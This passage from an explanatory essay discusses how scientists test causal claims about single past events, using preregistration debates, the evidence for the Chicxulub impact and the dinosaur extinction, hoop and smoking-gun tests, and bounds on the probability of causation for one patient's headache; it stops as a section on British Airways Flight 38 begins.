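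Rubin's answer is to call for more openness. In an earlier article, *Does Preregistration Improve the Interpretability and Credibility of Research Findings?* (2020), he distinguishes "historical transparency", which lets readers compare a study with its original plan, from "contemporary transparency", which lets them examine its current reasoning and evidence. He questions whether historical transparency adds anything to contemporary transparency. For example, if the apple researcher publishes all her data, readers can see every outcome she measured.

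This would solve much of the problem, but a researcher can't disclose choices she did not notice making. In *Preregistration is hard, and worthwhile*, Brian Nosek and colleagues say that the value of preregistration lies in reducing this unnoticed flexibility. But it does not remove all of it. Maziarz cites researchers who watched a preregistered clinical trial in the Netherlands and found that its staff made some decisions without considering any alternative. The staff could not have preregistered those decisions because they did not recognize them as choices.

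Szollosi and colleagues raise a different objection in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, arguing that how well a statistical test can assess a theory depends entirely on how closely the statistical model matches the theory. Suppose a theory is only that a drug "protects the heart". It does not imply that the drug will lower blood pressure rather than prevent strokes, so a researcher who registers one of these outcomes in advance has chosen arbitrarily. If the trial finds no effect, she can keep the theory and try the other outcome. Registering the outcome still lowers the risk of a chance finding, but the trial is a weak test of the theory.

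### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo holds that a hypothesis passes a severe test only if it would probably have failed had it been false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives her example of a teacher who calculates her students' average exam score. Although she was bound to arrive at an average that fitted the scores, a false average would not have fitted them. As with Howson's urn, the data support her claim well even though she derived it from them.

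Mayo contrasts this with a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail biting. The researchers compared so many pairs that they would probably have found some strong correlations even if none of the experiences had any effect, so picking out the strongest correlation does not test it severely. Hitchcock and Sober object that Mayo has changed the question. With the exam scores, she asks whether this particular claim could have fitted the data if it were false. With the infants, she asks whether the search would have produced some claim or other. Mayo replies that both questions belong to a single idea of severity. Whoever is right, the investigator at the bend needs to ask both questions, and the 64% came from asking the second.

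One of Mayo's examples is a claim about what caused a single event. During the 1919 eclipse, an instrument at Sobral in Brazil gave a measurement of the bending of starlight that appeared to refute general relativity. Astronomers rejected the measurement because they concluded that the Sun's heat had damaged the instrument's mirror. Although they reached this explanation after the fact and it removed an inconvenient result, Mayo argues that the evidence had tested it severely. Another philosopher, Hudson, argues that there was legitimate reason to doubt that the measurement was unreliable. Mayo and Hudson disagree about the evidence concerning the mirror, and the date of the explanation does not settle that disagreement.

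So a test can be severe without preregistration, but a registered plan can help other people judge how severe it is. The psychologist Daniël Lakens defends preregistration for this reason. Maziarz reports Rubin's reply that a plan helps only if researchers may not depart from it. That seems too strict when a researcher explains a departure openly, since readers can then weigh it, but it is fair when she does not disclose the departure.

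### Does preregistration work in practice?

Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar ones that were not preregistered (*Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, presented at a 2025 congress on peer review). They found no difference in how often results were significant or in the size of the effects, but the preregistered studies had larger samples, averaging 960 people against 537. In a wider set of 300 preregistered studies, the published papers were often inconsistent with the plans.

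Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, found that hypotheses in parapsychology, the study of supposed psychic abilities, found support far less often when researchers had preregistered them. They examined a University of Edinburgh registry whose administrators review every plan for a confirmatory study, ask researchers to resolve ambiguities, and do not let them change or withdraw the plan once testing starts. Of 100 hypotheses in the registry's completed studies, 16 found support, compared with 95 of 204 (46.6%) in studies published in the same journals without preregistration. If psychic abilities do not exist and the experiments were otherwise sound, about 5% should have found support, so the registry probably did not remove every source of error. Wiseman and Watt mention poor randomisation and unreported studies as possible sources. They also warn that researchers chose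 whether to register, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

A stricter arrangement is the Registered Report, in which a journal reviews the plan and promises to publish the study whatever the results. Pick, Takola and colleagues, in *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology*, call the evidence for ordinary preregistration mixed and the evidence for Registered Reports much clearer. In one comparison they cite, 44% of Registered Reports had positive results, compared with 96% of standard articles. Some of this difference may come from Registered Reports including negative results that would otherwise have gone unpublished.

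Preregistration seems to help most when the plan is specific and someone holds the researchers to it. Maziarz doubts that even a perfect plan would be enough, because researchers who want a novel result can preregister a design chosen to produce one. This problem would show up only across a whole field, however carefully each team kept to its plan.

### Fixing a hypothesis when the event is over

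The investigator at the bend can't write down her hypothesis before the accident, but preregistration allows the data to exist already, as long as she hasn't seen them. Maziarz quotes Lakens and colleagues, who define a preregistered plan as one "demonstrably created without access to the data that will be analyzed".

Suppose nobody has yet read the recording from the car's electronics. The investigator can write down what each explanation implies about the recording before she opens it. If the tyre burst first, one wheel's speed should change before the driver turns the steering wheel sharply. If he swerved to avoid a deer, the sharp turn should come first. She can also write down how probable she thinks each pattern is under each explanation, so that she can't adjust the numbers to fit what she finds. If two explanations imply the same pattern, she will know in advance that she can't use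 the recording to choose between them.

She should also list the other candidates she has considered and the records she plans to check for each, so that readers can allow for the size of her search. Like Penny, she can build her explanation from the wreck and the road and commit to it before opening the recording. This works only once for each record, and only if she can't already guess what it contains. If a colleague has told her that the wheel's speed changed first, for example, she is no longer predicting it.

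Old records even have an advantage over new experiments. In *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, Dellsén (2025) argues that data are less likely to have been manipulated or fabricated if a scientist accommodated them than if she predicted them. A scientist who has publicly committed to a prediction has a motive to make the data agree with it. The car's electronics stored their measurements before anyone had an explanation of the accident to defend. As long as nobody has altered the recording since, the investigator can predict its contents without having had any chance to influence them.

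## The extinction of the dinosaurs: testing a past event by its traces

About 66 million years ago, 75–85% of the species on Earth died out, including the dinosaurs. In many parts of the world, a thin layer of clay marks this extinction. Geologists call it the K–T boundary because it separates Cretaceous (K) rocks from Tertiary (T) rocks. Like the recording from the car's electronics, the clay formed before anyone had an explanation to defend.

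Before 1980, palaeontologists had many explanations for the extinction of the dinosaurs and little evidence to choose between them. The philosopher Carol Cleland lists several in *Prediction and Explanation in Historical Natural Science* (2011), including a pandemic, climate change, a nearby exploding star, volcanoes and a meteorite. Most palaeontologists suspected that nobody would ever know which was correct.

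### An excess of iridium

The geologist Walter Alvarez wanted to know how long the clay had taken to form. His father Luis, a physicist, suggested measuring its iridium, a metal that falls to Earth in meteorite dust at a roughly constant rate. The longer the clay took to form, the more iridium it should contain. The Earth's crust has very little iridium of its own, because most of the metal sank as the planet formed. In *Mass extinctions caused by large bolide impacts*, Luis Alvarez puts its abundance in the crust at a ten-thousandth of that in meteorites.

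The clay contained far more iridium than ordinary dust could explain. Alvarez, Alvarez and colleagues (1980), in *Extraterrestrial Cause for the Cretaceous-Tertiary Extinction*, reported about 30 times the background level in Italy, 160 times in Denmark and 20 times in New Zealand. They proposed that an object about 10 km across had struck the Earth and thrown up dust that blocked the sunlight, so that plants stopped growing and food chains collapsed.

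This hypothesis combines two claims, that a large object struck the Earth and that the impact caused the extinctions. The iridium is evidence mainly for the first. Cleland argues that the Alvarezes did not merely fit their hypothesis to the iridium, because other people had suggested an impact before anyone measured it. She seems right about the claim that something struck the Earth. But the Alvarezes used the amount of iridium to estimate the object's size, so the amount cannot also support that estimate.

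The iridium could also have come from volcanoes, which bring up material from the Earth's mantle, where there is more iridium than in the crust. At about the same time, lava was covering at least a million square kilometres of India, in a region called the Deccan Traps. Geologists needed other traces to choose between an impact and volcanoes.

### Shocked quartz and a buried crater

A large impact creates enough pressure to fracture quartz along intersecting sets of parallel planes. Geologists had found such "shocked" quartz only in meteorite craters and at the sites of nuclear explosions. In 1984 Bruce Bohor and colleagues reported it in the K–T clay, and geologists also found it in the same layer around the world.

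Defenders of the volcanic explanation suggested that violent eruptions could also shock quartz in this way. Since this was a general claim, geologists could test it at other volcanoes, and their fieldwork did not support it. Studies of ash from other eruptions also cast doubt on whether volcanoes could spread so much iridium around the globe.

Cleland (2002), in *Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science*, points out that nobody had predicted the shocked quartz before it was found. It still tested the impact hypothesis, because it was use-novel (it had not been used to construct the hypothesis) and was much more probable given an impact than given volcanic eruptions.

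An object 10 km across should also have left a crater well over 100 km wide and as old as the clay. Two geophysicists, Antonio Camargo and Glen Penfield, had already found a candidate in the late 1970s while looking for oil on Mexico's Yucatán Peninsula. Penfield could not get evidence that it was a crater and gave up. In 1990 he contacted Alan Hildebrand and obtained rock samples that suggested an impact. In *Chicxulub crater*, published a year later, Hildebrand, Penfield and colleagues described a buried circular structure 180 km across. Measurements of gravity and magnetism showed its outline, and the rocks included broken fragments with signs of shock.

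*New links between the Chicxulub impact structure and the Cretaceous/Tertiary boundary* (1992) then used core samples to argue that this crater was a source of the material in the boundary clay. The structure was first found before Alvarez and colleagues published their hypothesis, so it is like the investigator's photograph of the skid marks.

### Did the impact kill the dinosaurs?

By then most geologists accepted that something had struck the Earth. Palaeontologists had been slower to accept that this impact caused these extinctions. In the early 1980s the fossil record was too imprecise to show whether species had vanished within a few years or at various times over 10,000 to 500,000 years. Some groups seemed to have been dying out well before the clay formed.

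The palaeontologist Peter Ward looked for the last ammonites, sea animals with coiled shells. If the impact killed them, they should have been alive until it happened. In cliffs on the Spanish side of the Bay of Biscay, the highest ammonite he found lay 10 metres below the boundary, which suggested that they had died out thousands of years before the impact. He later found plenty of ammonites right up to the boundary a short distance up the coast, in France. Other researchers found abundant pollen from flowering plants up to the base of the clay. Above the clay, they found fern spores instead. Ferns quickly colonise devastated ground, as they did after Mount St Helens erupted.

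Ward kept looking after a disappointing result, which is how researchers often arrive at false matches. That matters less here because, if ammonites everywhere had died out thousands of years before the impact, he would not have found them next to the clay at any cliff, unless erosion had moved old fossils into younger rock.

Cleland accepts that the iridium does not rule out a pandemic that killed the dinosaurs shortly before or after an unrelated impact, but this would be a remarkable coincidence. Suppose objects this large strike the Earth once in 100 million years. If fossils show only that the extinctions fell within the same 500,000 years as the impact, an unrelated impact had a 1 in 200 chance of falling in that period. If they narrow the period to 10,000 years, the chance drops to 1 in 10,000. But geologists also look for impacts at other mass extinctions. Alvarez and colleagues count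 five great extinctions in 570 million years, which raises the chance of at least one coincidence this close to about 1 in 2,000.

Precise dating has also become the main test of the volcanic explanation. In 2019 two teams published new dates for the Deccan lavas. Blair Schoene and colleagues found four periods of intense eruption, one of which began tens of thousands of years before the impact. Courtney Sprain and colleagues concluded that about three-quarters of the lava erupted after the extinctions. In 2020 Pincelli Hull and colleagues used ancient temperatures and models of the carbon cycle to argue that a major release of volcanic gas began and ended well before the impact, and that only the impact coincided with the extinctions.

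These results favour the impact as the main cause, but they do not rule out a contribution from the eruptions. Schoene and colleagues think that both contributed. The impact could have caused the extinctions even if volcanoes had already made some species more vulnerable.

### Choosing between common causes

Cleland thinks scientists who study the distant past usually work as they did here. They find puzzling traces, propose several rival causes, and look for another trace that one cause explains better than the others. She calls such a trace a smoking gun. An experimenter can repeat a test with one condition changed to check whether something else produced the result. Geologists cannot repeat the end of the Cretaceous, so they have to find evidence that already exists.

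The rival causes are usually common causes, meaning single events that would explain several traces together. Iridium and shocked quartz appear in the same thin layer all over the world. That would be a strange coincidence if they were unrelated, but one impact explains both.

The philosopher Elliott Sober objects that scientists should not prefer a common cause unless they have specific reasons to expect one. He imagines that bread prices in Britain and sea levels in Venice have both risen for two centuries, though neither affects the other and nothing causes both. Cleland answers that two rising trends are not an improbable combination, so they don't call for a common cause. She accepts that the preference can mislead people. Palaeontologists studying the end of the Permian period, about 250 million years ago, first looked for the cause of a single long extinction. Better dating then showed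 two extinctions about 10 million years apart, and they began looking for a cause of each.

Sober's warning is still useful where researchers know little about how often such traces occur together by chance. But they know a good deal about this for the K–T clay, because ordinary rock layers contain neither the iridium nor the shocked quartz.

Cleland also claims that prediction plays little part in this kind of work. She uses "prediction" to mean something that scientists could deduce from the hypothesis and their background knowledge. Nobody could deduce an excess of iridium from an impact, since the object might have contained little iridium, or geological processes might have scattered the iridium. Scientists still take seriously the idea that an impact caused the Permian extinctions, although they have found no excess of iridium from that time.

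Turner (2013), in *Historical geology*, thinks this definition is too narrow. He suggests that a hypothesis predicts a piece of evidence, relative to a rival, if it makes the evidence more probable than the rival does. In that sense, the impact hypothesis predicts the iridium relative to the hypothesis of a pandemic. Turner adds that nobody could have tailored the impact hypothesis to fit the ammonites Ward later found in France, so these fossils have the novelty that many philosophers value in a prediction.

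Much of this disagreement is about the word "prediction". Cleland agrees that the French ammonites support the impact hypothesis, and says they would be just as significant if Ward had found them by accident.

### Hoop tests and smoking-gun tests

Some traces are useful mainly when an investigator finds them, and others mainly when she looks for them and they are missing. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera has named both kinds of test.

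In a hoop test, the investigator looks for something that should be there if the hypothesis is true, but could easily be there even if the hypothesis is false. If a burst tyre overturned the car, the tyre should be flat afterwards. Suppose the probability of finding it flat is 0.95 if it burst first, and 0.5 if the driver swerved first, since the accident itself may have damaged it. A flat tyre then supports the burst hypothesis only slightly, but an intact one is strong evidence against it.

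In a smoking-gun test, she looks for evidence that may well be absent even if the hypothesis is true, but would hardly ever be there if it were false. For example, a camera in a following car might have filmed the tyre bursting on the approach to the bend. Suppose the probability that she would find such a film is 0.3 if the tyre burst first, because most cars have no camera, and 0.01 if it did not, because she might misread a blurred picture.

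| Test | Probability of the trace if the tyre burst first | Probability if the driver swerved first | Likelihood ratio if found | Likelihood ratio if missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop (flat tyre) | 0.95 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Smoking gun (film) | 0.3 | 0.01 | 30 | about 0.7 |

If she starts with even odds, a flat tyre raises the probability of a burst to about 66%, while an intact tyre lowers it to 9%. Finding the film would raise it from 50% to 97%, but finding no film would lower it only to 41%.

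The search for the crater was a smoking-gun test. Cleland notes that oceans cover 70% of the Earth and that the moving sea floor would almost certainly have destroyed a crater there. Geologists therefore had at most about a 0.3 chance of finding the crater even if an object had struck. Suppose they had a 0.01 chance of finding one of the right size and age if no such impact had occurred. These probabilities are the same as for the film, and never finding a crater would have weakened the hypothesis only slightly.

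This may also explain why people disagree about how much Chicxulub mattered. Cleland says it was not pivotal, because the iridium and the quartz had already convinced most scientists. Hildebrand, in The Scientist's *Geology*, says the discovery of the crater and nearby debris "dramatically changed" the debate. A likelihood ratio of 30 would raise an undecided geologist's confidence in the impact from 50% to 97%, but it would barely affect one who was already 99.9% sure. Cleland also argues that a crater in one place is weak evidence of worldwide destruction, whereas iridium and quartz from around the world are direct evidence of it.

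A hypothesis fails a hoop test when a trace is missing that would almost certainly be there if the hypothesis were true. Ward's search in Spain was not such a test, because ammonites might have died out early there while they flourished a few miles away, as they apparently did. If careful searches all over the world had found no ammonites near the boundary, that would have been much stronger evidence against the impact as their killer.

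The weakest part of a smoking-gun test is usually the estimate of how unlikely the trace would be if the explanation were false. A meteorite from Mars, ALH84001, contains tiny crystals of the mineral magnetite. About a quarter of them have a shape and purity that, when Cleland wrote in 2002, scientists had seen only in crystals made by bacteria. The researchers who found the crystals called them a smoking gun for life on Mars. Most other scientists were unconvinced, because some unknown process without life might produce the same crystals. In the case of shocked quartz, geologists had at least checked whether volcanoes produce it.

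### Traces that survive and traces that do not

Cleland expects a discriminating trace to exist because of what the philosopher David Lewis, in 1979, called the asymmetry of overdetermination. An event usually leaves many more effects than anyone would need to infer that it happened.

When a baseball breaks a window, for example, a few pieces of glass are enough to show that the window broke, and many different handfuls would do. The batter could have prevented the accident by not hitting the ball, but to hide it afterwards, someone would have to remove the ball and every piece of glass. Cleland relates this asymmetry to familiar physical facts, such as the fact that broken glass never reassembles itself and that ripples spread outwards from a stone dropped in a pond.

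Causes do not determine their effects in the same way. A short circuit will burn a house down only if there is something flammable nearby and no sprinkler puts the fire out. Cleland thinks this is why experimenters work so hard to control the surrounding conditions, while geologists who lack one trace can hope to rely on another. Even without the iridium, she says, the shocked quartz, droplets of glass and thick deposits of soot would have been good evidence of an impact.

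Turner objected in *Local Underdetermination in Historical Science* (2005) that even if Lewis is right, the evidence may not settle what happened. Time scatters and destroys traces, and those that remain legible may fit two explanations equally well. He gave the colours of dinosaurs as an example of something palaeontologists would never discover.

Cleland replied in 2011 that a degraded trace is not necessarily lost, because instruments improve. The Chicxulub crater lies under a kilometre of younger rock, but gravity measurements revealed it. Research on dinosaur colour also supports her reply. In 2008 Jakob Vinther and colleagues identified grains of pigment in a fossil bird feather, and in 2010 two teams used such grains to infer the colour patterns of two small feathered dinosaurs.

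Turner's example was unlucky, but his argument still holds. Lewis's thesis requires only that the traces exist somewhere, even as light travelling away through space. Cleland herself allowed in 2002 that some might be too small, scattered or complicated for humans to decode. Her successes show that people have been too pessimistic about particular traces, but they cannot show how many past events left no readable traces, since nobody can list those events. Adrian Currie adds in a 2021 article (abstract on PhilArchive) that what scientists can learn also depends on how they produce, select and look after their data.

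A hoop test is much weaker when the trace in question may not have survived. Suppose a trace would have been left with probability 0.95 under one hypothesis and 0.5 under its rival, but has only a one-in-five chance of surviving, whichever hypothesis is true. The probabilities of finding it fall to 0.19 and 0.10. If it is found, the ratio of the probabilities is still 1.9. If it is missing, the ratio is 0.81/0.90, or 0.9, where it would have been 0.1 had the trace been sure to survive. An absence that would have nearly refuted the hypothesis is now almost no evidence against it. Traces can disappear within hours as well as over millions of years, as when ice suspected of causing a crash melts.

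## One patient's headache: from a controlled trial to a single case

Unlike geologists, medical researchers can run controlled trials, but even a perfect trial usually leaves open whether a drug worked for a particular patient.

Ann has a headache and wonders whether an aspirin would get rid of it. She takes one, the headache goes, and she wonders whether the aspirin got rid of it. *Fitting Science Into Legal Contexts* (Dawid, Faigman and Fienberg, 2014) classes her first question as one about the effects of causes and her second as one about the causes of effects. Most experiments address the first kind of question, but courts usually want an answer to the second. *Differential Etiology*, by Sanders, Faigman and colleagues, explains that in a lawsuit over a harmful substance, the claimant has to prove both that the substance can cause an injury and that it caused hers.

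Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017), in *The Probability of Causation*, imagine a very large trial in which 30% of people with headaches recover if they take aspirin and 12% recover if they don't. These rates are all Ann needs when she is deciding whether to take aspirin for her headache. Once her headache has gone, she knows that she took the aspirin and recovered. She doesn't know the probability of causation, which here is the probability that she would still have had the headache without the aspirin.

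### Why the trial gives only a range

We can sort 100 hypothetical people like Ann by what would happen to each of them with aspirin and without it. The table shows two ways the numbers could turn out.

| | Aspirin prevents nobody's recovery | Aspirin prevents as many recoveries as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Recover only with aspirin | 18 | 30 |
| Recover either way | 12 | 0 |
| Recover only without aspirin | 0 | 12 |
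| Don't recover either way | 70 | 58 |
| **Total who recover with aspirin** | 30 | 30 |
| **Total who recover without aspirin** | 12 | 12 |

Researchers can observe only the totals, which are the same in both columns. Since Ann took aspirin and recovered, she is one of the 30. In the left-hand column, 18 of those 30 recovered because of the aspirin, so the probability of causation is 60%. In the right-hand column, all 30 did, so it is 100%.

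To see that these are the extremes, let x be the proportion of people who recover only with aspirin. Then 0.30 − x recover either way, x − 0.18 recover only without aspirin, and 0.88 − x don't recover either way. None of these proportions can be negative, so x lies between 0.18 and 0.30. The probability of causation is x/0.30, so it lies between 60% and 100%.

The same reasoning works for any trial. If RR is the recovery rate with the treatment divided by the rate without it, the probability of causation is

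- at least 1 − 1/RR (or zero, if RR is less than 1), and
- at most P(no recovery without treatment) / P(recovery with treatment), or 1 if that ratio is greater than 1.

For aspirin, RR is 0.30/0.12, or 2.5, which gives the lower bound of 60%. The ratio for the upper bound, 0.88/0.30, is more than 1, so that bound is 100%. The upper bound becomes useful when most people recover without the drug. If 90% recovered with a drug and 60% without it, the probability of causation would lie between 33% and 44%, so a patient who took the drug and recovered would probably have recovered without it.

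A larger trial of the same kind would measure the 30% and the 12% more precisely, but it would not narrow Ann's range, because both columns of the table produce exactly those figures. To choose between the columns, researchers would need to see what happens to the same person, with the same headache, both with aspirin and without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes, which the statistician Paul Holland called the fundamental problem of causal inference.

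Many researchers assume that a treatment never prevents a recovery. That leaves only the possibility in the left-hand column and makes the probability of causation exactly 60%. The assumption may be reasonable for aspirin, but this trial can't confirm it. The trial could only have refuted it, if fewer people had recovered with aspirin than without.

In a civil case, the claimant usually has to show that her claim is more likely true than not. If exposure to a substance more than doubles the risk of a disease, the lower bound, 1 − 1/RR, is above 50%, so she meets this standard. Some courts won't let an expert testify that a substance caused an illness unless studies show at least a doubling of risk (Bryant and Reinert, 2003, *The Legal System's use of Epidemiology*). But a smaller increase doesn't show that the substance probably wasn't the cause. If exposure raises the risk from 12% to 18%,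 the probability of causation could be anywhere from 33% to 100%. Dawid and colleagues sympathize with a judge who must decide whether a claim is more likely true than not when the best available answer is "between 0.4 and 0.8".

### Is Ann like the people in the trial?

The calculation assumes that the researchers assigned people to aspirin at random, and that the trial was large enough that chance differences between the groups didn't matter. Otherwise, the 12% might not be the rate at which the aspirin group would have recovered without aspirin. The calculation also assumes that Ann resembles the participants in how she responds.

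This second assumption can fail because Ann chose to take the tablet. An onlooker who sees her reach for the aspirin may infer that her headache is unusually bad, and that she was less likely than the participants to recover, with or without the tablet. Ann already knew how bad her headache was, so she learns nothing new from her own choice. Dawid and colleagues call these assumptions "highly restrictive" and say they will often be inappropriate.

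But people's choices can also be informative. In 2000, Jin Tian and Judea Pearl showed how to combine a trial with records of people who decided for themselves. The trial shows that only 12% of people with headaches would recover without aspirin. Suppose that, in the records, 12% of all people with headaches skipped the aspirin and recovered. Then nobody who took aspirin would have recovered without it, and if Ann makes her choices as these people do, the probability that aspirin caused her recovery is 100%. The figures will rarely match so neatly, but such records can settle a question that a larger trial would leave open.

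### Facts about Ann and about how aspirin works

Ann can also narrow the range by finding out what distinguishes her from other patients. In another of Dawid and colleagues' examples, 36% of patients recover with the drug and 18% without, so the range is 50% to 100%. Half of the patients have a certain characteristic, such as a particular type of headache. Among them, 60% recover with the drug and 12% without. If Ann has this type of headache, the range becomes 80% to 100%.

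Among the other patients, only 12% recover with the drug and 24% without it. If Ann is one of these, the range widens to 0–100%. If she doesn't know which type she has, the range is still 67–100%, because five out of six people who recover with the drug have the type it helps.

Her own medical history could help even more. Suppose her headaches go away within half an hour one time in 50 if she takes nothing, and half the time if she takes aspirin. If this headache was like the others, the probability that the aspirin got rid of it is at least 1 − 0.02/0.5, or 96%. If her untreated headaches never went away that quickly, the probability would be 100%, as it is for syphilis and paresis. Bryant and Reinert cite asbestosis and mesothelioma as "signature" diseases, which indicate asbestos exposure in much the same way.

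Knowing how aspirin works can lower the upper end of the range. Dawid and colleagues consider a drug that acts only through one intermediate step, which we can imagine as a fall in some chemical in the blood. The chemical falls in 25% of people who take aspirin and in 2.5% of those who don't. If it falls, 90% of people recover, and if it doesn't, 10% do. These figures again produce recovery rates of 30% and 12%, but the probability of causation now lies between 60% and 76%, even if nobody tests Ann's blood. The upper bound is lower because a quarter of the people who recover after taking aspirin do so without a fall in the chemical, and aspirin can hardly ever be the reason they recover.

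If a doctor tests Ann's blood and finds that the chemical fell, the chance that aspirin caused the fall is at least 1 − 0.025/0.25, or 90%. The chance that the fall caused her recovery is at least 1 − 0.1/0.9, or 89%. If the two steps are independent, we can multiply these bounds, so the chance that aspirin caused her recovery is at least 80%. If the chemical didn't fall, that chance is at most about 3%.

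Dawid, Humphreys and Musio (2019), in *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators*, show that observing many intermediate steps between a cause and its supposed effect does not necessarily make the connection obvious, though some political scientists hope it will. In their example, a medicine raises the share of healthy children from one third to two thirds, so the probability that it cured a particular healthy child who took it is between 50% and 100%. If the medicine works through a long chain of similar steps, finding that every step occurred might raise the lower bound only from 50% to 58%.

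A different causal chain can give a stronger result. Suppose a child can get a medicine only by prescription, and the medicine cures every child who would otherwise be ill. If researchers find that a child with a prescription took the medicine, the probability that the prescription made her well is exactly two thirds. No evidence about intermediate steps could guarantee a higher probability, because a third of the children would have been well anyway. For Ann's headache, the corresponding limit is 88%.

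So a missing step can rule out a cause, but finding every step can't prove it. To be more certain, Ann needs evidence about whether something else would have cured her headache.

### Can doctors judge a case without a control group?

The evidence-based medicine movement asks doctors to base treatment on systematic research, and it generally regards randomised trials as the best evidence of whether a treatment works. Cartwright opposes a strong lobby within the movement whose members doubt that anyone can tell whether a treatment worked for a particular patient.

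The sceptics have good reason to worry, since many conditions go away without treatment and patients may improve because they expect to. In *How Can We Know What Made the Ratman Sick?*, Cartwright discusses the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum, who raised these problems about psychoanalysis. Josef Breuer's patient seemed to lose her neurotic symptoms when he got her to recall painful memories, but Grünbaum saw no convincing reason to think the recall had relieved them.

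Some judges have taken a similar view. Bryant and Reinert quote a court in a breast implant case that rejected case reports as evidence of causation because they "lack controls". Bryant and Reinert reply that observant doctors, not statistical studies, discovered that thalidomide causes birth defects. Researchers first identified most substances that cause birth defects through case reports and clinical studies, because these substances tend to produce distinctive patterns of defects.

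The headache and thalidomide cases differ in how often the outcome occurs without the supposed cause. Headaches often go away untreated, so one recovery is weak evidence that aspirin works. If a pattern of defects hardly ever occurs without the drug, a few cases can be strong evidence that the drug causes them, even without a control group. Doctors still need to know roughly how rare the defects are, but they can learn this from ordinary experience.

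Cartwright also argues that the sceptics already accept singular causal claims, because they accept trials. If more people recover in the aspirin group than in the other group, and the groups were otherwise alike, then aspirin must have caused some of the recoveries. In *How to Learn about Causes in the Single Case* (2022), she calls this "anonymous" evidence, since it doesn't show which people the aspirin helped. "Individualized" evidence concerns a particular person.

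This argument shows that a treatment can cause one person's recovery, but a sceptic could agree and still deny that anyone can tell whose recovery it caused. To answer this objection, Cartwright needs to show that individualized evidence exists.

### Cartwright's catalogue of evidence

The checks on the emetic that may have saved Cartwright from poisoning came from a general catalogue of evidence for singular causal claims. Applied to Ann's headache, it looks like this:

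- **The character of the effect.** The headache should fade when aspirin would be expected to work, and by about the right amount. If it stopped ten seconds after she swallowed the tablet, the aspirin wasn't responsible.
- **Intermediate steps.** The tablet should have dissolved, and the drug should have reached her blood.
- **Support factors.** These are other conditions that a cause needs in order to work, as a match needs oxygen to light. Ann must have kept the tablet down, and her headache must have been a kind that aspirin can relieve.
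- **Side effects.** These are further things to expect if the aspirin relieved her pain. If she also had a sore ankle, it should have hurt less.
- **Elimination of alternatives.** She should look for other things that might have cured the headache, such as a nap or a cup of coffee.

Cartwright calls the elimination of alternatives indirect evidence, because it concerns other possible causes, and the rest direct evidence. She defends the catalogue with an equation that statisticians also use to explain why trials work:

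O(i) = α(i)T(i) + W(i).

Here O(i) is the outcome for person i, such as how much Ann's pain fell, and T(i) is the treatment that person received. W(i) is the contribution of causes that work independently of the treatment, such as a nap. α(i) is how much each unit of treatment helps that person, and it depends on the support factors.

In an ideal trial, the difference between the two groups' average outcomes equals the average of α(i). If that average is above zero, the treatment must have helped somebody. Cartwright's catalogue provides evidence about the values for one person. Whether Ann kept the tablet down is evidence about her α(i), and whether she had a nap is evidence about her W(i). Someone who accepts the equation as a justification for trials has little reason to reject these checks in principle.

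The equation also shows how strong each kind of evidence can be. If Ann could rule out every alternative, it would follow that the aspirin cured her headache. A side effect would be equally conclusive if it occurred when, and only when, the aspirin relieved the pain. Cartwright agrees that finding the intermediate steps is not conclusive, since something else may have produced them or intervened after the last one. She therefore suggests also looking for evidence that each step produced the next.

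Ann may not know the right equation, a problem that Cartwright admits may be "the killer". If we know nothing about how a cause might produce its effect, we don't know which intermediate steps or side effects to look for, and the catalogue is useless. In her paper on the Ratman, she said that we must leave the verdict open unless we have a good experiment on the individual or a great deal of background knowledge. In the later chapter she is more optimistic about how often we know enough, although she still offers no rule for how much evidence is enough. She points out that trials have no such rule either, because researchers have to judge how far a real trial falls short of an ideal one.

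One of Cartwright's examples is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986. Investigators concluded that a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets had failed. NASA redesigned the boosters, and the next shuttle flew safely 975 days after the accident. She uses this to show how far people trust conclusions about single events. The safe flight is only weak evidence that the investigators were right, because 24 shuttle missions had returned safely with the old boosters. The evidence for the failed seal has to come mainly from the accident and from what engineers knew about such seals.

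### A cause that makes no difference

The probability of causation is about whether the outcome would have happened anyway, which can be the wrong question. Cartwright gives the example of a trainee assassin who shoots a president dead while an experienced assassin stands beside him. If the trainee hadn't fired, the other assassin would have, and the president would still have died. But the trainee killed him. Philosophers call this pre-emption, because the trainee's shot acted before the backup could.

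Ann's sister might have been waiting with an ibuprofen tablet that would have worked just as quickly. In that case, Ann would have recovered without the aspirin, but the aspirin still cured her headache. A blood test that found aspirin and no ibuprofen could confirm that the aspirin cured her, but it would not show what would have happened if she had not taken it.

Some philosophers reply that although the president's death didn't depend on the trainee, a chain of events connected them, each depending on the one before. The bullet's flight depended on his pulling the trigger, and the wound depended on the bullet's flight. Cartwright doubts that we can always find a chain of events so close together that no backup could step in between them. She also thinks this reply gives up the original idea that a cause must make a difference to its final effect. In her view, a cause has to contribute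 to its effect, and making a difference is only a common sign that it did.

Even when there is no backup cause, the question "would it have happened anyway?" is incomplete until someone says what would have replaced the cause. Dawid and colleagues note that if Ann hadn't taken two aspirins, she might have taken three, or taken paracetamol, or gone to bed with a wet towel around her head. The range of 60% to 100% applies only if she would otherwise have done what the people without aspirin did in the trial.

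They also warn against speaking of "the cause" as if there could be only one. Suppose Ted smokes, lives beside a polluted road, and develops a lung cancer that needed both the smoke and the pollution. The probability of causation is then 100% for each. These probabilities don't have to add up to 100%, because the causes aren't mutually exclusive.

Pre-emption matters to accident investigators, who often look for a root cause, the factor whose removal would have prevented the accident. Suppose the car on the bend overturned when its tyre burst, but a patch of oil a few metres ahead would have overturned it anyway. Tyre marks that end before the oil show that the burst tyre overturned the car. But removing only the burst tyre or only the oil would not have prevented the accident, so by that definition it has no single root cause, even though the investigator knows what caused it.

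## British Airways Flight 38: how an accident investigation tests a cause

On 17 January 2008, a British Airways Boeing 777 arriving from Beijing was about 720 feet above the ground, on its final approach to London Heathrow, when its right engine lost thrust. The left engine lost thrust seven seconds later. The aircraft hit the grass 330 metres short of the runway and slid to a stop. All 152 people on board got out, one of them with a broken leg.

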